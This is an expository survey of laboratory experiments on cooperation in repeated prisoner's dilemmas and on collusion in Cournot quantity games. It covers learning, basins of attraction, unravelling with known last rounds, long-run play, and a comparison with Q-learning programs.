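Roth and Murnighan introduced random endings in a 1978 experiment and found that δ, the probability of another round, had only a modest effect. Cooperation in the first round rose from 19 per cent at δ = 0.105 to 36 per cent at δ = 0.895. In their next experiment, in 1983, it was 18 per cent at the lowest δ, 37 per cent at 0.5 and 29 per cent at the highest. Roth still called the evidence equivocal in 1995.

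The subjects in these experiments played just one repeated game under each set of conditions. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the pooled data to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have found in 1978 if their subjects had played more repeated games.

| First-round cooperation | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in 1978 | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate for first repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
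| Estimate for seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate for fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In the first repeated game, raising δ from its lowest to its highest value increases cooperation by an estimated 13 percentage points, close to the 17 that Roth and Murnighan found. By the fifteenth game, the estimated increase is 61 points. People evidently need to play several repeated games before they respond fully to the chance of further rounds.

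The overall levels of cooperation differ more, perhaps because the early experiments were unusual in other ways. Subjects played against a programmed strategy, and the best player won a prize. Such a prize rewards finishing ahead of the others, so two cooperators who both earn a lot of points do not both gain from it.

### With one partner and from partner to partner

Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) reports data that separate changes during play with one partner from changes across partners. In the experiment, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played in large sessions where nobody met the same partner twice. Dal Bó also arranged the pairings so that a student's behaviour could not affect anyone that student would meet later.

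At δ = 3/4, students cooperated in 40 per cent of all rounds with their first partner, 28 per cent with their third and 46 per cent with their tenth. The rate fluctuated but trended upward after the early dip. In games with a single round, cooperation fell from 26 per cent with the first partner to 5 per cent with the tenth.

Within a repeated game, however, cooperation fell before partly recovering. In games with the fourth and later partners, at δ = 3/4, it averaged 46 per cent in the first round, 41 per cent in the second, 35 per cent in the fourth and 25 per cent in the seventh, then rose gradually to about 31 per cent by round twelve. Dal Bó attributes the fall partly to players punishing defectors, and the later rise to some of these punishments ending. Only about 18 per cent of such games reach a seventh round, so the later averages come from fewer pairs.

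Cooperation can fall in this way even if no player changes strategy. Suppose half the players use Grim, half always defect, and they meet at random. Half of all first-round choices are cooperative. From the second round on, only pairs of two Grim players still cooperate, and these make up a quarter of all pairs, so the cooperation rate falls to a quarter. If Dal Bó's students had all used one of these two strategies, cooperation would have fallen from 46 per cent in the first round to 21 per cent in the second. The actual fall was much slower, so many students must have used more forgiving strategies than Grim.

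Having more rounds to play does not explain the cooperation either. In games of exactly four rounds, students cooperated 35 per cent of the time in the first round and 11 per cent in the last. First-round cooperation was 11 percentage points higher in games with a random ending at δ = 3/4, which also lasted four rounds on average.

Dal Bó also tested how closely people respond to the equilibrium condition, using two similar payoff tables at δ = 1/2. With one, cooperation could be an equilibrium only if δ was at least 0.54, and both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds. With the other, the threshold was 0.45, and both cooperated in 19 per cent.

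Students' earlier games also affected how often they cooperated. At δ = 1/2, they cooperated 15 per cent of the time if they had just played single-round games, but 38 per cent if they had just played games with δ = 3/4. Dal Bó compares this to coordination games, where earlier play can set a precedent.

### How players learn what to expect

In the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to begin a repeated game by cooperating if their previous partner had begun by cooperating. The new partner was usually someone else, so subjects were not simply returning a favour. The result fits the idea that people learn by using each partner's behaviour to estimate how many others will cooperate. Subjects were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of fifteen rounds than after one of five, even though the length of one game does not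 help predict the length of the next.

In their 2011 paper, Dal Bó and Fréchette turned this into a learning model. Each simulated player starts with a belief about how many partners use tit-for-tat and how many always defect. After every repeated game, the player revises this belief based on the partner's first move. The player then usually picks whichever of the two strategies has the higher expected payoff, but sometimes makes a mistake. The researchers fitted the model separately to each student whose first moves varied and assumed the others would never change. They then simulated 1,000 sessions for each version of the game.

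The simulated averages were within about 5 percentage points of the real ones. A close fit is expected, since the model's settings came from the same students, but the model can also simulate play far beyond fifty minutes. With δ = 3/4 and a reward of 48 points, simulated cooperation rises to nearly 100 per cent. With a reward of 32, it falls to about the level of single-round games, and no simulated session reached full cooperation. With δ = 1/2 and a reward of 48, it stays at around 40 per cent after hundreds of repeated games. If the model is right, more practice would not bring that last group any closer to the joint optimum.

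Students' strategies late in the sessions differed in much the same way. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated which mix of six strategies, allowing for occasional mistakes, best fitted the students' choices. At δ = 3/4 with a reward of 32, the estimate was 65 per cent Always Defect and 35 per cent tit-for-tat. With a reward of 48, nobody appeared to use Always Defect, and tit-for-tat was the most common strategy, at 56 per cent. In their later survey, Always Defect and two cooperative strategies that punish defection, Grim and tit-for-tat, together accounted for most behaviour in 15 of 17 sets of conditions.

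More recently, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked subjects to estimate how likely their partner was to cooperate. The estimates were generally accurate and consistent with the strategies the subjects themselves chose. In games with random endings, however, a typical estimate for the first round differed by about 20 percentage points from the share of cooperators the subject had met, so a model in which people learn only from past partners is incomplete.

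Aoyagi and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that subjects in these games also slightly underestimated how often their partners would cooperate in the early rounds. Their expectations for the first round rose with practice but stayed below actual cooperation. Such pessimism could slow a group's progress toward the joint optimum, especially if its members are close to the point at which Grim becomes worthwhile.

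When both players cooperate in the first round, much of their doubt about whether the other will cooperate in the second disappears. Late in the sessions, only 10 per cent of players' estimates of the first-round cooperation rate were within 10 per cent of the true rate. After both players had cooperated in the first round, 66 per cent of their estimates for the second round were that accurate.

Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked instead which strategies subjects expected others to use. These expectations differed widely among subjects and strongly predicted who would cooperate. They became more accurate with experience, and most subjects chose strategies that would do well if their expectations were right. This supports the main idea behind the basin, that a person's decision to cooperate depends on how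 much they trust their partner to cooperate.

Experience can even reverse which of two groups cooperates more. Aoyagi and colleagues describe experiments by John Kagel and co-authors in which either one person or a team of two made each player's decisions. Teams cooperated less than individuals at first but learned to cooperate more than them. An experimenter who stopped after one repeated game would have concluded that teams cooperate less.

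### More than two players

Larger groups make cooperation riskier in a repeated dilemma if one defector is enough to spoil it, for the same reason that they make the minimum-effort game riskier. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) uses this reasoning to extend the basin-of-attraction measure to larger groups.

In their game, a defector earns $9 more than a cooperator would in one version and $1 more in another, whatever the others do. A cooperator earns $20 if every other member cooperates. If anyone else defects, the cooperator earns $2 in the $9 version and $10 in the $1 version. When everyone defects, each earns $11 in either version. With two players, the $9 version has the same g and ℓ as the 7-5-3-1 game, and δ is 3/4, so the basin is 1/3.

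In a group of four, a player who considers Grim needs all three others to play it. If they choose independently, each with probability p, the chance of this is p³. It has to reach 1/3, so p must be at least 0.69. For a group of N players in which g and ℓ are equal, the formula is:

basin = [(1 − δ)g/δ]^(1/(N − 1))

If players instead expected the others either all to cooperate or all to defect, group size would make no difference. To test this, Vespa and colleagues chose two pairs of games with the same basin but different group sizes and costs. They recruited 252 students in Pittsburgh, who played 20 repeated games without being able to talk. The table shows cooperation in the last five games.

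| Players | Cost of cooperating | Basin | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79% | 41% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 36% | 18% |

At a cost of $9, increasing the group from two players to four almost eliminated cooperation. The extended basin also predicted cooperation after the first round fairly well. That cooperation was similar in the two games with a basin of 0.33 and much lower in the others.

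The basin was a poor guide to the first round, though. Even when it was the same, students were far more willing to try cooperating when a failed attempt cost them $1 than when it cost $9. In groups of ten, no member ever saw all nine others cooperate in the last five repeated games, so the 18 per cent who cooperated in later rounds only lost money. A large group can therefore have a moderate cooperation rate and still never reach the joint optimum.

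### Longer games

Until recently, few experimenters had combined a high chance of continuing with generous rewards for cooperation. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports such games with 240 new subjects in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. The games used the same payoffs as the 2011 experiment, with rewards of 40 and 48 points and δ at 0.9 and 0.95, and the paper combines the results with those of earlier studies. The table shows cooperation over all rounds and all repeated games, with the basin of Always Defect in brackets.

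| | Reward of 32 | Reward of 40 | Reward of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 | 8% (1) | 21% (0.72) | 45% (0.38) |
| δ = 0.75 | 19% (0.81) | 60% (0.27) | 68% (0.16) |
| δ = 0.9 | 36% (0.22) | 80% (0.09) | 89% (0.06) |
| δ = 0.95 | 52% (0.10) | 83% (0.05) | 88% (0.03) |

At the two higher values of δ and the two higher rewards, cooperation was between 80 and 89 per cent, close to the joint optimum. Most of these subjects cooperated conditionally. Grim, tit-for-tat and their close variants accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of the estimated strategies.

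The basin predicts cooperation less well in the column for a reward of 32. At δ = 0.95 the basin there is 0.10, smaller than the 0.16 for a reward of 48 at δ = 0.75, yet people cooperated 52 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent. They also cooperated far less at a basin of 0.22 in this column than at 0.27 in the next. One possible explanation is that the basin measure underweights the immediate temptation to defect. With a reward of 32, defecting on a cooperator earns an extra 18 points at once, compared with only 2 points when the reward is 48. Another is that these subjects may have had less chance to learn, because there is time for fewer games when each one lasts longer. In one earlier experiment with this reward, subjects played 21 repeated games at δ = 0.9 but only 7 at δ = 0.95.

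Kasberger and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to compare people with Q-learning programs, which choose actions by trial and error according to the payoffs they have received. With the standard settings, the programs cooperated less than people in all twelve combinations, although the difference was not always statistically significant. At δ = 0.75 and a reward of 40, people cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the programs less than 1 per cent, although the programs had far more rounds to learn. Programs that experimented more cooperated slightly more than people at δ = 0.95 with the two higher rewards, but still almost never cooperated at δ = 0.75 with a reward of 40. People probably cooperate more in that game because they start out expecting some of their partners to cooperate, and do not have to discover by accident that cooperation can earn them more.

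## Prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round

Backward induction implies that selfish players who know which round is last should defect from the start. In experiments, most players don't, at least at first. In two well-known studies, people played a ten-round game many times to test whether they would learn to defect sooner, and the results were opposite.

### Two experiments that disagreed

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 ten-round games, with a different anonymous partner in each game. The students sat in separate rooms, announced their choices by intercom and wrote down their reasons. If both players cooperated in a round, each earned 60 pfennigs, and if both defected, each earned 10. If only one defected, the defector earned 145 and the cooperator lost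 50.

In the first two games, hardly any pairs cooperated for even four rounds in a row. By the thirteenth game, 16 of the 18 pairs cooperated from the start until one or both players defected near the end, after which both defected in every round. The students then began to defect earlier. On average, they intended to start defecting in round 9.2 of game 13 and round 7.4 of game 25.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that players began defecting later as they gained experience. In their main condition, 14 people played 20 ten-round games with changing partners. On average, the first defection came in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last.

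The payoffs were too similar to explain much of the disagreement. On the rescaled measures, the temptation g was 1.7 in the German experiment and 1.67 in the American one, and the loss ℓ was 1.2 and 1.33. But the two teams measured different things. Selten and Stoecker's averages start at game 13 and cover only games in which both partners had cooperated for at least four rounds in a row. When a student's partner defected first, the researchers used the student's notes and stated expectations to work out when the student would have defected. Andreoni and Miller's average covers every pair from the first game on, including the many whose cooperation never got started.

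### Two kinds of learning

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, argue that players in these games learn two things, which move the averages in opposite directions. They first learn to use a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round or until the partner defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for the rest of the game. A player with a threshold of 8 defects from round 8 at the latest. A threshold of 1 is the same as Always Defect, and a threshold beyond the last round is the same as Grim.

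Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting instead. In an example from Embrey and colleagues, a player wants to use a threshold of 5 but succeeds in only 60 per cent of early games, then in all later ones. If the player defects in round one whenever the plan fails, and partners never defect first, the player first defects in round 3.4 on average in early games (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1) and in round 5 in later ones. First-round cooperation rises from 60 to 100 per cent, although the player's intended threshold has not changed.

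Players also learn to defect before their partners do. Suppose two people play ten rounds of the 7-5-3-1 game and one of them has a threshold of 10. The other can earn:

| Other player's first defection | Earnings over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Never | 9 × 5 + 1 = 46 |
| Round 10 | 9 × 5 + 3 = 48 |
| Round 9 | 8 × 5 + 7 + 3 = 50 |
| Round 8 | 7 × 5 + 7 + 2 × 3 = 48 |

A player's best reply is to start defecting one round before the partner does. If most players come to defect from round 9, the best reply is to defect from round 8, and so on back to round 1. Researchers call this unravelling. It follows the steps of backward induction, but players take each step only after seeing what others do. In an experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee, teams of two tried to defect one round before their opponents, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same.

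A hypothetical eight-round game illustrates how the two kinds of learning affect the averages. Some pairs cooperate until both players defect in the same round, and the other pairs defect throughout.

| Stage | Pairs that cooperate at first | Round in which those pairs defect | First defection, all pairs | Cooperation rate, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 8 | 4.5 | 44% |
| Middle | 90% | 6 | 5.5 | 56% |
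| Late | 100% | 4 | 4.0 | 38% |

Among pairs that cooperate at first, defection comes earlier at each successive stage. But more pairs start cooperating between the early and middle stages, so the overall cooperation rate rises and the average first defection comes later. Averaging over all pairs up to the middle stage would therefore give Andreoni and Miller's result, while looking only at pairs with established cooperation would give Selten and Stoecker's.

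### Five earlier experiments

Embrey and colleagues looked for this pattern in the raw data from five earlier experiments, with 340 subjects in 15 sessions. The experiments were by Andreoni and Miller, Dal Bó (2005), Russell Cooper and co-authors, Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth, and Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea. They did not include Selten and Stoecker's data. The table compares the first and last repeated games in some of these experiments.

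| | Rounds | g | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperation, first round | First defection | Play that fits a threshold strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó | 4 | 1.17 | 33% → 20% | 44% → 32% | 2.0 → 1.6 | 68% → 80% |
| Friedman and Oprea | 8 | 4 | 33% → 33% | 43% → 67% | 2.3 → 3.5 | 43% → 90% |
| Friedman and Oprea | 8 | 0.67 | 44% → 69% | 50% → 87% | 3.1 → 6.1 | 47% → 87% |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 10 | 2.33 | 38% → 66% | 61% → 93% | 3.2 → 7.4 | 42% → 81% |
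| Andreoni and Miller | 10 | 1.67 | 17% → 47% | 36% → 86% | 1.5 → 5.5 | 29% → 79% |

The overall cooperation rate rose with experience in ten-round games and fell in games of two or four rounds. Threshold strategies became more common in every experiment with games of four or more rounds. The two experiments in which subjects played 20 repeated games also showed signs of unravelling. Cooperation fell quickly in the last round. In earlier rounds it rose and then fell once cooperation in the following round had become rare, but first-round cooperation was still rising when these experiments ended.

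Most of these experiments had only a few sessions, so none of them is strong evidence on its own. The *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a p-value of about 0.05 for the growth of threshold strategies in all five experiments together, using a conservative test that allows for the small number of independent groups.

### Why longer games begin more cooperatively

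Embrey and colleagues argue that people cooperate more in longer games because each extra round adds to what two cooperators can earn together, while a player who tries Grim against a defector still loses only once. This is simpler than the explanation many researchers had assumed, which was that reasoning backward through ten rounds is harder than through two.

Their measure adapts the basin of Always Defect to a game of exactly H rounds. It is the formula for random endings with H in place of the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ):

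basin = ℓ / [(H − 1) + ℓ − g]

In a ten-round game with g and ℓ both 1, the basin is 1/(9 + 1 − 1) = 1/9, or about 0.11. A player who thinks there is at least an 11 per cent chance that the partner plays Grim does at least as well with Grim as with Always Defect. In a four-round game with the same payoffs, the basin is 0.33.

The measure is the same for a game of exactly four rounds and one that lasts four rounds on average, but Dal Bó's students cooperated less in the first round when the length was fixed. One reason may be that Grim is never the best reply when the last round is known, because a player can always gain by defecting in that round.

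### Easy and hard payoffs

Embrey and colleagues ran a new experiment with 212 New York University students to separate the effect of a game's length from that of its basin. In every version, players earned 51 points each if both cooperated and 39 each if both defected. With the easy payoffs, a lone defector earned 63 and a lone cooperator 22, so g was 1 and ℓ was 1.42. With the hard payoffs, a lone defector earned 87 and a lone cooperator 5, so g was 3 and ℓ was 2.83. Games lasted four or eight rounds, and each student played 20 or 30 games with the same length and payoffs. The table compares repeated games 1–15 with 16–30.

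| | Basin | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperation, last round | First defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29% → 20% | 15% → 9% | 4% → 3% | 1.5 → 1.3 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% → 45% | 28% → 21% | 10% → 4% | 1.9 → 1.7 |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% → 57% | 35% → 33% | 8% → 4% | 2.8 → 3.1 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% → 88% | 60% → 55% | 9% → 3% | 5.3 → 5.3 |

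Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the easy four-round game and the hard eight-round game had the same basin of attraction. If people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason backward, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. In the first 15 games, first-round cooperation was 49 per cent in both.

Embrey and colleagues conclude that length affects initial cooperation mainly through the basin. The later games support this less clearly, since first-round cooperation was 12 percentage points higher in the eight-round game. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12 to 0.26, depending on the test), but with only three sessions of each game, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

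The easy eight-round game shows both kinds of learning most clearly. Cooperation over all rounds was 48 per cent in the first repeated game, 61 per cent in the eighth and 52 per cent in the thirtieth. Friedman and Oprea's subjects played only eight repeated games with each set of payoffs, and an experiment of that length would have shown only the rise. In the easy game, meanwhile, first-round cooperation climbed to nearly 90 per cent. Among pairs that got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier with every ten repeated games.

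### What might happen after thirty games

To predict what would happen with more practice, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student. It resembles the one Dal Bó and Fréchette used for games with random endings, but its simulated players choose from more strategies, including every possible threshold, and usually carry them out more accurately with practice.

After 1,000 simulated repeated games with the easy payoffs and eight rounds, cooperation was still above 80 per cent in round one but had fallen to 20 per cent in round four and 9 per cent in round five, and the overall trend was still slowly downward. Cooperation fell below 10 per cent much sooner in the other three versions. When the researchers gave the simulated players from the easy eight-round game the hard payoffs, their cooperation also fell below 10 per cent, in fewer than 50 repeated games. The payoffs therefore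 seem to explain most of the difference in how fast cooperation fell, rather than differences in how the students learned.

Unravelling is slow with the easy payoffs partly because players lose little by defecting slightly too late. In the students' last games, the most profitable threshold was 5 or 6, but those who used a later one earned only slightly less. Embrey and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation might eventually level off above zero.

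Selten and Stoecker's own learning model shows how uncertain such predictions are. In the model, players may plan to defect one round earlier next time if their partner defected first or both defected in the same round, and one round later if they defected first themselves. In one set of calculations for a very large population, players have a 10 per cent chance of moving earlier after both defect together and a 50 per cent chance of moving later after defecting first. Nearly everyone ends up defecting in one of the last three rounds if the chance of moving earlier after the partner defects first is 35.5 per cent, but in one of the first three if it is 35.6 per cent.

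### Twenty days of play

*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports a direct test of long-run play, in which people returned every weekday for four weeks. The researchers recruited 113 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each repeated game consisted of ten rounds of the 7-5-3-1 game, which gives a basin of 0.11. Subjects played 20 repeated games a day with randomly changing, anonymous partners, for up to 400 in all. The 94 people who completed at least 18 of the 20 days earned $107 on average. Those who dropped out had cooperated about as much as those who stayed.

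On the first day, over 80 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round. For about a week, defection started earlier from day to day, much as it had in the student experiments. From day 7 on, the round of first defection no longer changed significantly from one day to the next. In 15 to 20 per cent of repeated games, nobody defected.

Overall cooperation never fell below 84 per cent. With these payoffs, efficiency equals the cooperation rate, so the players gained at least 84 per cent of what full cooperation would have added to the equilibrium payoff. (Mao and colleagues describe this as 84 per cent of the maximum possible payout, but since constant defection already earns 60 per cent of the maximum, the players actually earned about 94 per cent.)

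Fifty-eight of the 94 players gradually began to defect earlier, typically from round 8, 9 or 10. The other 36, whom Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators, hardly ever defected first. From day 7 on, they followed Grim in at least 80 per cent of their games. In a survey after the experiment, 33 of them said they had resisted the temptation to defect first.

The resilient cooperators earned significantly less than the others on every day after the first, though the difference was probably modest. If 40 per cent of players never defect first and the rest defect from round 9, resilient cooperators earn an average of 46.4 points per repeated game and the others earn 47.6.

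Some players gave up on cooperating. One wrote, "I was only being cheated over and over again in the final rounds", and began defecting in round ten, then in round nine and finally in round eight. Mao and colleagues note that a one-day experiment would have greatly overestimated the number of committed cooperators.

### How a minority can stop the unravelling

Defecting early lowers a selfish player's earnings whenever the partner would have gone on cooperating. Suppose 40 per cent of players are resilient cooperators, who never defect first, and the rest all defect from round 7. A selfish player who defects from round 6 earns 44 points against either type. One who waits until round 10 earns 52 against a resilient cooperator and 40 against the others, or 44.8 on average. Because waiting earns more, selfish players have no reason to keep moving their first defection earlier.

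If more than 10 per cent of players are resilient cooperators and everyone else always defects, a player earns more on average by cooperating until round 10 than by always defecting. Cooperating until round 10 earns 52 points against a resilient cooperator and 28 against a defector, while always defecting earns 34 and 30. In simulations by Mao and colleagues, cooperation also unravelled completely when the share of resilient cooperators was below about 10 per cent. When it was 40 per cent, most of the selfish players defected from round 8, 9 or 10, and cooperation remained stable for 4,000 repeated games. But the simulated resilient cooperators could not change their strategy, so the simulations cannot show whether real resilient cooperators would eventually give up.

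David Kreps and three co-authors showed in 1982 that selfish players may cooperate until near the end of a game if they think their partner might be a conditional cooperator. Selten and Stoecker objected that the theory predicts this pattern from the first game on, whereas their students needed about a dozen games to learn to cooperate and then defect near the end. Andreoni and Miller later designed their experiment to test the theory. Subjects cooperated more when they had a 50 per cent chance of facing a computer program that played tit-for-tat than when the chance was 0.1 per cent. Other subjects changed partners after each of 200 rounds, so they had no reason to build a reputation, but they still cooperated at a steady rate. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people are genuinely altruistic.

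### Whether the decline really ends

The four weeks of play are evidence against a decline in cooperation that continues at its early pace, but they do not rule out the much slower decline that Embrey and colleagues predict. Mao and colleagues identified the stable period by comparing each day with the next, and changes too small to detect that way could still add up over two weeks. Cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 also recovered overnight by 17 and 14 percentage points, so some of the stability may come from breaks that students who play 30 games in a single afternoon do not have.

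The subjects played in two separate pools of 56 and 57 people, so there were only two independent groups. Each player played 400 repeated games with about 55 possible partners, and so met each partner about seven times. The players could not recognise one another but could reasonably infer that they were meeting the same people again. Some said that cooperating was in their own interest because the experiment was so long. Others mentioned fairness, guilt or concern for their partners, but the experiment cannot show how many would have kept cooperating with people they would never meet again.

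Nor is it known how many resilient cooperators there would be with other payoffs or in shorter games. The calculation behind the 10 per cent figure gives a general formula for the share needed to make cooperation worthwhile when everyone else always defects:

minimum share = ℓ / [(H − 1) + ℓ]

The minimum share is 12 per cent for Selten and Stoecker's game. Three of their 35 students, or 9 per cent, never intended to defect in the second half of the experiment, and explained in their notes that this was a matter of principle. For the four games played by the New York students, the minimum share with easy payoffs is 17 per cent over eight rounds and 32 per cent over four. With hard payoffs, it is 29 per cent over eight rounds and 49 per cent over four. Nobody has yet had people play any of these four games for weeks.

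## What happens over hundreds of rounds

Mao and colleagues' experiment ran for four weeks, but each repeated game lasted only ten rounds. Players who stay together for hundreds of rounds can come to behave very differently from how they began. In experiments on one type of game that stopped after about 50 rounds, play moved away from the joint optimum and settled at an outcome even worse for the players than the Nash equilibrium. When a later team ran such a game for 1,200 rounds, play reversed direction and moved toward the joint optimum.

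### A game about how much to produce

Two firms make the same product at no cost, and each decides how many units to make. The price is 12 minus the total number of units, so each extra unit lowers the price for both firms. Economists call this a Cournot game.

If one firm makes 4 units, the other earns q × (8 − q) by making q units, so it earns the most by also making 4. The Nash equilibrium is therefore 4 units each, with a profit of 16 per firm. Their combined profit is highest when each makes 3 units and earns 18. But a firm whose rival makes 3 units can earn 20.25 by making 4.5, which leaves the rival with 13.5. The game is a social dilemma with many possible choices between full cooperation and full defection.

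| | Units per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Nash equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Full competition | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

The last column shows the most that customers would have paid for the units minus what they actually paid. Moving from the Nash equilibrium to the joint optimum raises the firms' combined profit by 4 but costs their customers 14, so it is optimal only for the firms. Outside the laboratory, such cooperation is collusion, which competition authorities try to prevent. In the experiments, a computer buys the units, so no real customers lose money.

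Firms can reach full competition by copying whoever earned the most. Suppose two firms each make 4 units and earn 16, and then one switches to 5 units. The price falls to 3, so that firm earns 15 and its rival earns 12. The firm that switched earns less than before, but more than its rival. If the rival copies it, both make 5 units and earn 10 each. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that makes more earns more, so copying eventually takes both firms to 6 units and no profit.

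### From competition to collusion

In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013), 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played 1,200 rounds of a quantity game in under two hours. Each round lasted four seconds, and a student's quantity stayed the same unless they clicked on a new one. The students knew that a single fixed rule determined everyone's payoffs, but not what the rule was. After each round, they saw a graph of the quantity and profit of everyone in their group. Half of them played in pairs and half in threes. They changed partners after 400 and 800 rounds, always within the same pool of six students, so there were six independent pools for each group size.

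The price rule differed from the one above. Customers spent the same total however much the firms produced, so the firms together earned the most when each produced the minimum of 0.1 units. The Nash quantity per firm was 3 units in pairs and 2.67 in groups of three, and the fully competitive quantity was 6 units in pairs and 4 in groups of three. The table shows the median quantity per firm and the efficiency calculated from average profits, where 0 is the Nash profit and 100 per cent is the joint optimum.

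| Rounds | Pairs: quantity | Pairs: efficiency | Threes: quantity | Threes: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 4.54 | −42% | 3.46 | −16% |
| 1–400 | 3.17 | 2% | 3.11 | −5% |
| 401–800 | 0.57 | 50% | 2.74 | 3% |
| 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 57% | 2.08 | 26% |

In the first 50 rounds, students in both group sizes earned less than they would have at the Nash equilibrium. Pairs often cut production to the Nash quantity after about 100 rounds and then kept cutting. In the last 400 rounds, the median profit in pairs was 68.5 out of a possible 69, but some pairs were still producing far more, so average efficiency was much lower.

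The groups of three changed more slowly. Friedman and colleagues describe their final quantities as deep in collusive territory, but the median had moved less than a quarter of the way from the Nash quantity to the optimum. Still, the median quantity fell in all twelve independent groups between the first 400 rounds and the last 400.

The students played the first 50 rounds in just over three minutes. In earlier experiments, 50 rounds took more than an hour, and the players became about as competitive as these students did. The students therefore seem to have needed more rounds of feedback, and extra time to think between rounds probably would not have helped them much.

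### Colluding without understanding the game

These students could hardly have restricted output for fear that a rival would go back to the Nash quantity, as a game theorist might, because they never learned what that quantity was. At the end of some sessions, the experimenters paid students to pick the more profitable of two replies to their rivals' quantities. All 12 students who had played in pairs wrongly thought that making 6 units against a rival's 3 would earn more than making 3. Making 6 would have earned 30 points, and making 3 would have earned 40. But all 12 knew that they could gain by deviating from a collusive outcome.

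Friedman and colleagues think the students got there by changing the simple rules they followed. In the first 50 rounds, students moved toward the quantity chosen by the firm producing the most, usually also the most profitable one. In the last 50, they moved toward the average quantity of the other firms in their group. Throughout, they also tended to repeat changes that had raised their own profit and reverse those that had lowered it. Repeating or reversing changes this way is a kind of learning from payoffs, which usually moves players toward the Nash equilibrium in public goods games.

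In the 12 − Q game, combining these later rules has the opposite effect. Suppose both firms make 5 units and cut their output together in steps of half a unit.

| Units per firm | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per firm | 10 | 13.5 | 16 | 17.5 | 18 | 17.5 |

Each time the firms cut output together, both profits rise until each firm produces 3 units, so they continue past the Nash quantity of 4 without noticing it. If both cut to 2.5, they earn less and turn back. If one firm cut alone from 4 units to 3.5, its profit would drop from 16 to 15.75 and it would reverse. The firms therefore have to move together, and matching makes them do so.

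Matching also works like tit-for-tat. If one firm raises its output, the other soon does the same, and both earn less until the first one backs down. Students became better at this with practice. In pairs, the average spell in which both earned more than the Nash profit grew from 24 rounds in the first 400 to 174 in the last 400. After a breakdown, they took an average of 68 rounds to return to collusion in the first 400 rounds and 14 in the last 400. The students knew when each series of 400 rounds would end, and collusion often collapsed shortly before then.

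These results may apply only to players who know little about the game. Friedman and colleagues note that when experimenters explain demand and costs, players tend to choose the best reply to their rivals' last quantities and end up at the Nash equilibrium. It is still unknown whether such players would also learn to collude over 1,200 rounds.

### Two firms, three firms, four firms

Shorter experiments had already shown that collusion depends on the number of firms. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier work and ran new games with two, three, four and five firms. They found some collusion with two firms and output near the Nash level with three. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at least the Nash quantity. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) lists several later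 experiments that also found more collusion in smaller groups.

More rounds could have changed this, as they did for the groups of three in Santa Cruz. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, a comment with the same title as the study it tests, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) had students in Heidelberg play 1,200 four-second rounds in six pairs and six groups of four. Groups stayed together throughout, which should have made collusion easier. The price was 100 minus the total quantity, and each unit cost 1 to make. The joint optimum was inside the permitted range, not at its edge as in Santa Cruz, so students could not reach it just by moving the slider all the way.

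| | Pairs | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum, per firm | 24.75 | 12.4 |
| Nash quantity, per firm | 33 | 19.8 |
| Full competition, per firm | 49.5 | 24.75 |
| Average, rounds 1–50 | 37.2 | 29.1 |
| Average, rounds 401–800 | 29.5 | 22.8 |
| Average, rounds 801–1,200 | 29.3 | 22.2 |

On average, the pairs again moved past the Nash quantity toward the optimum, but only three of the six sustained the joint optimum. The other three settled near the Nash equilibrium. In the groups of four, quantities fell for about 600 rounds and then levelled off, still above the Nash quantity on average. One group came close to the optimum around round 800 but did not stay there, and three groups remained near full competition.

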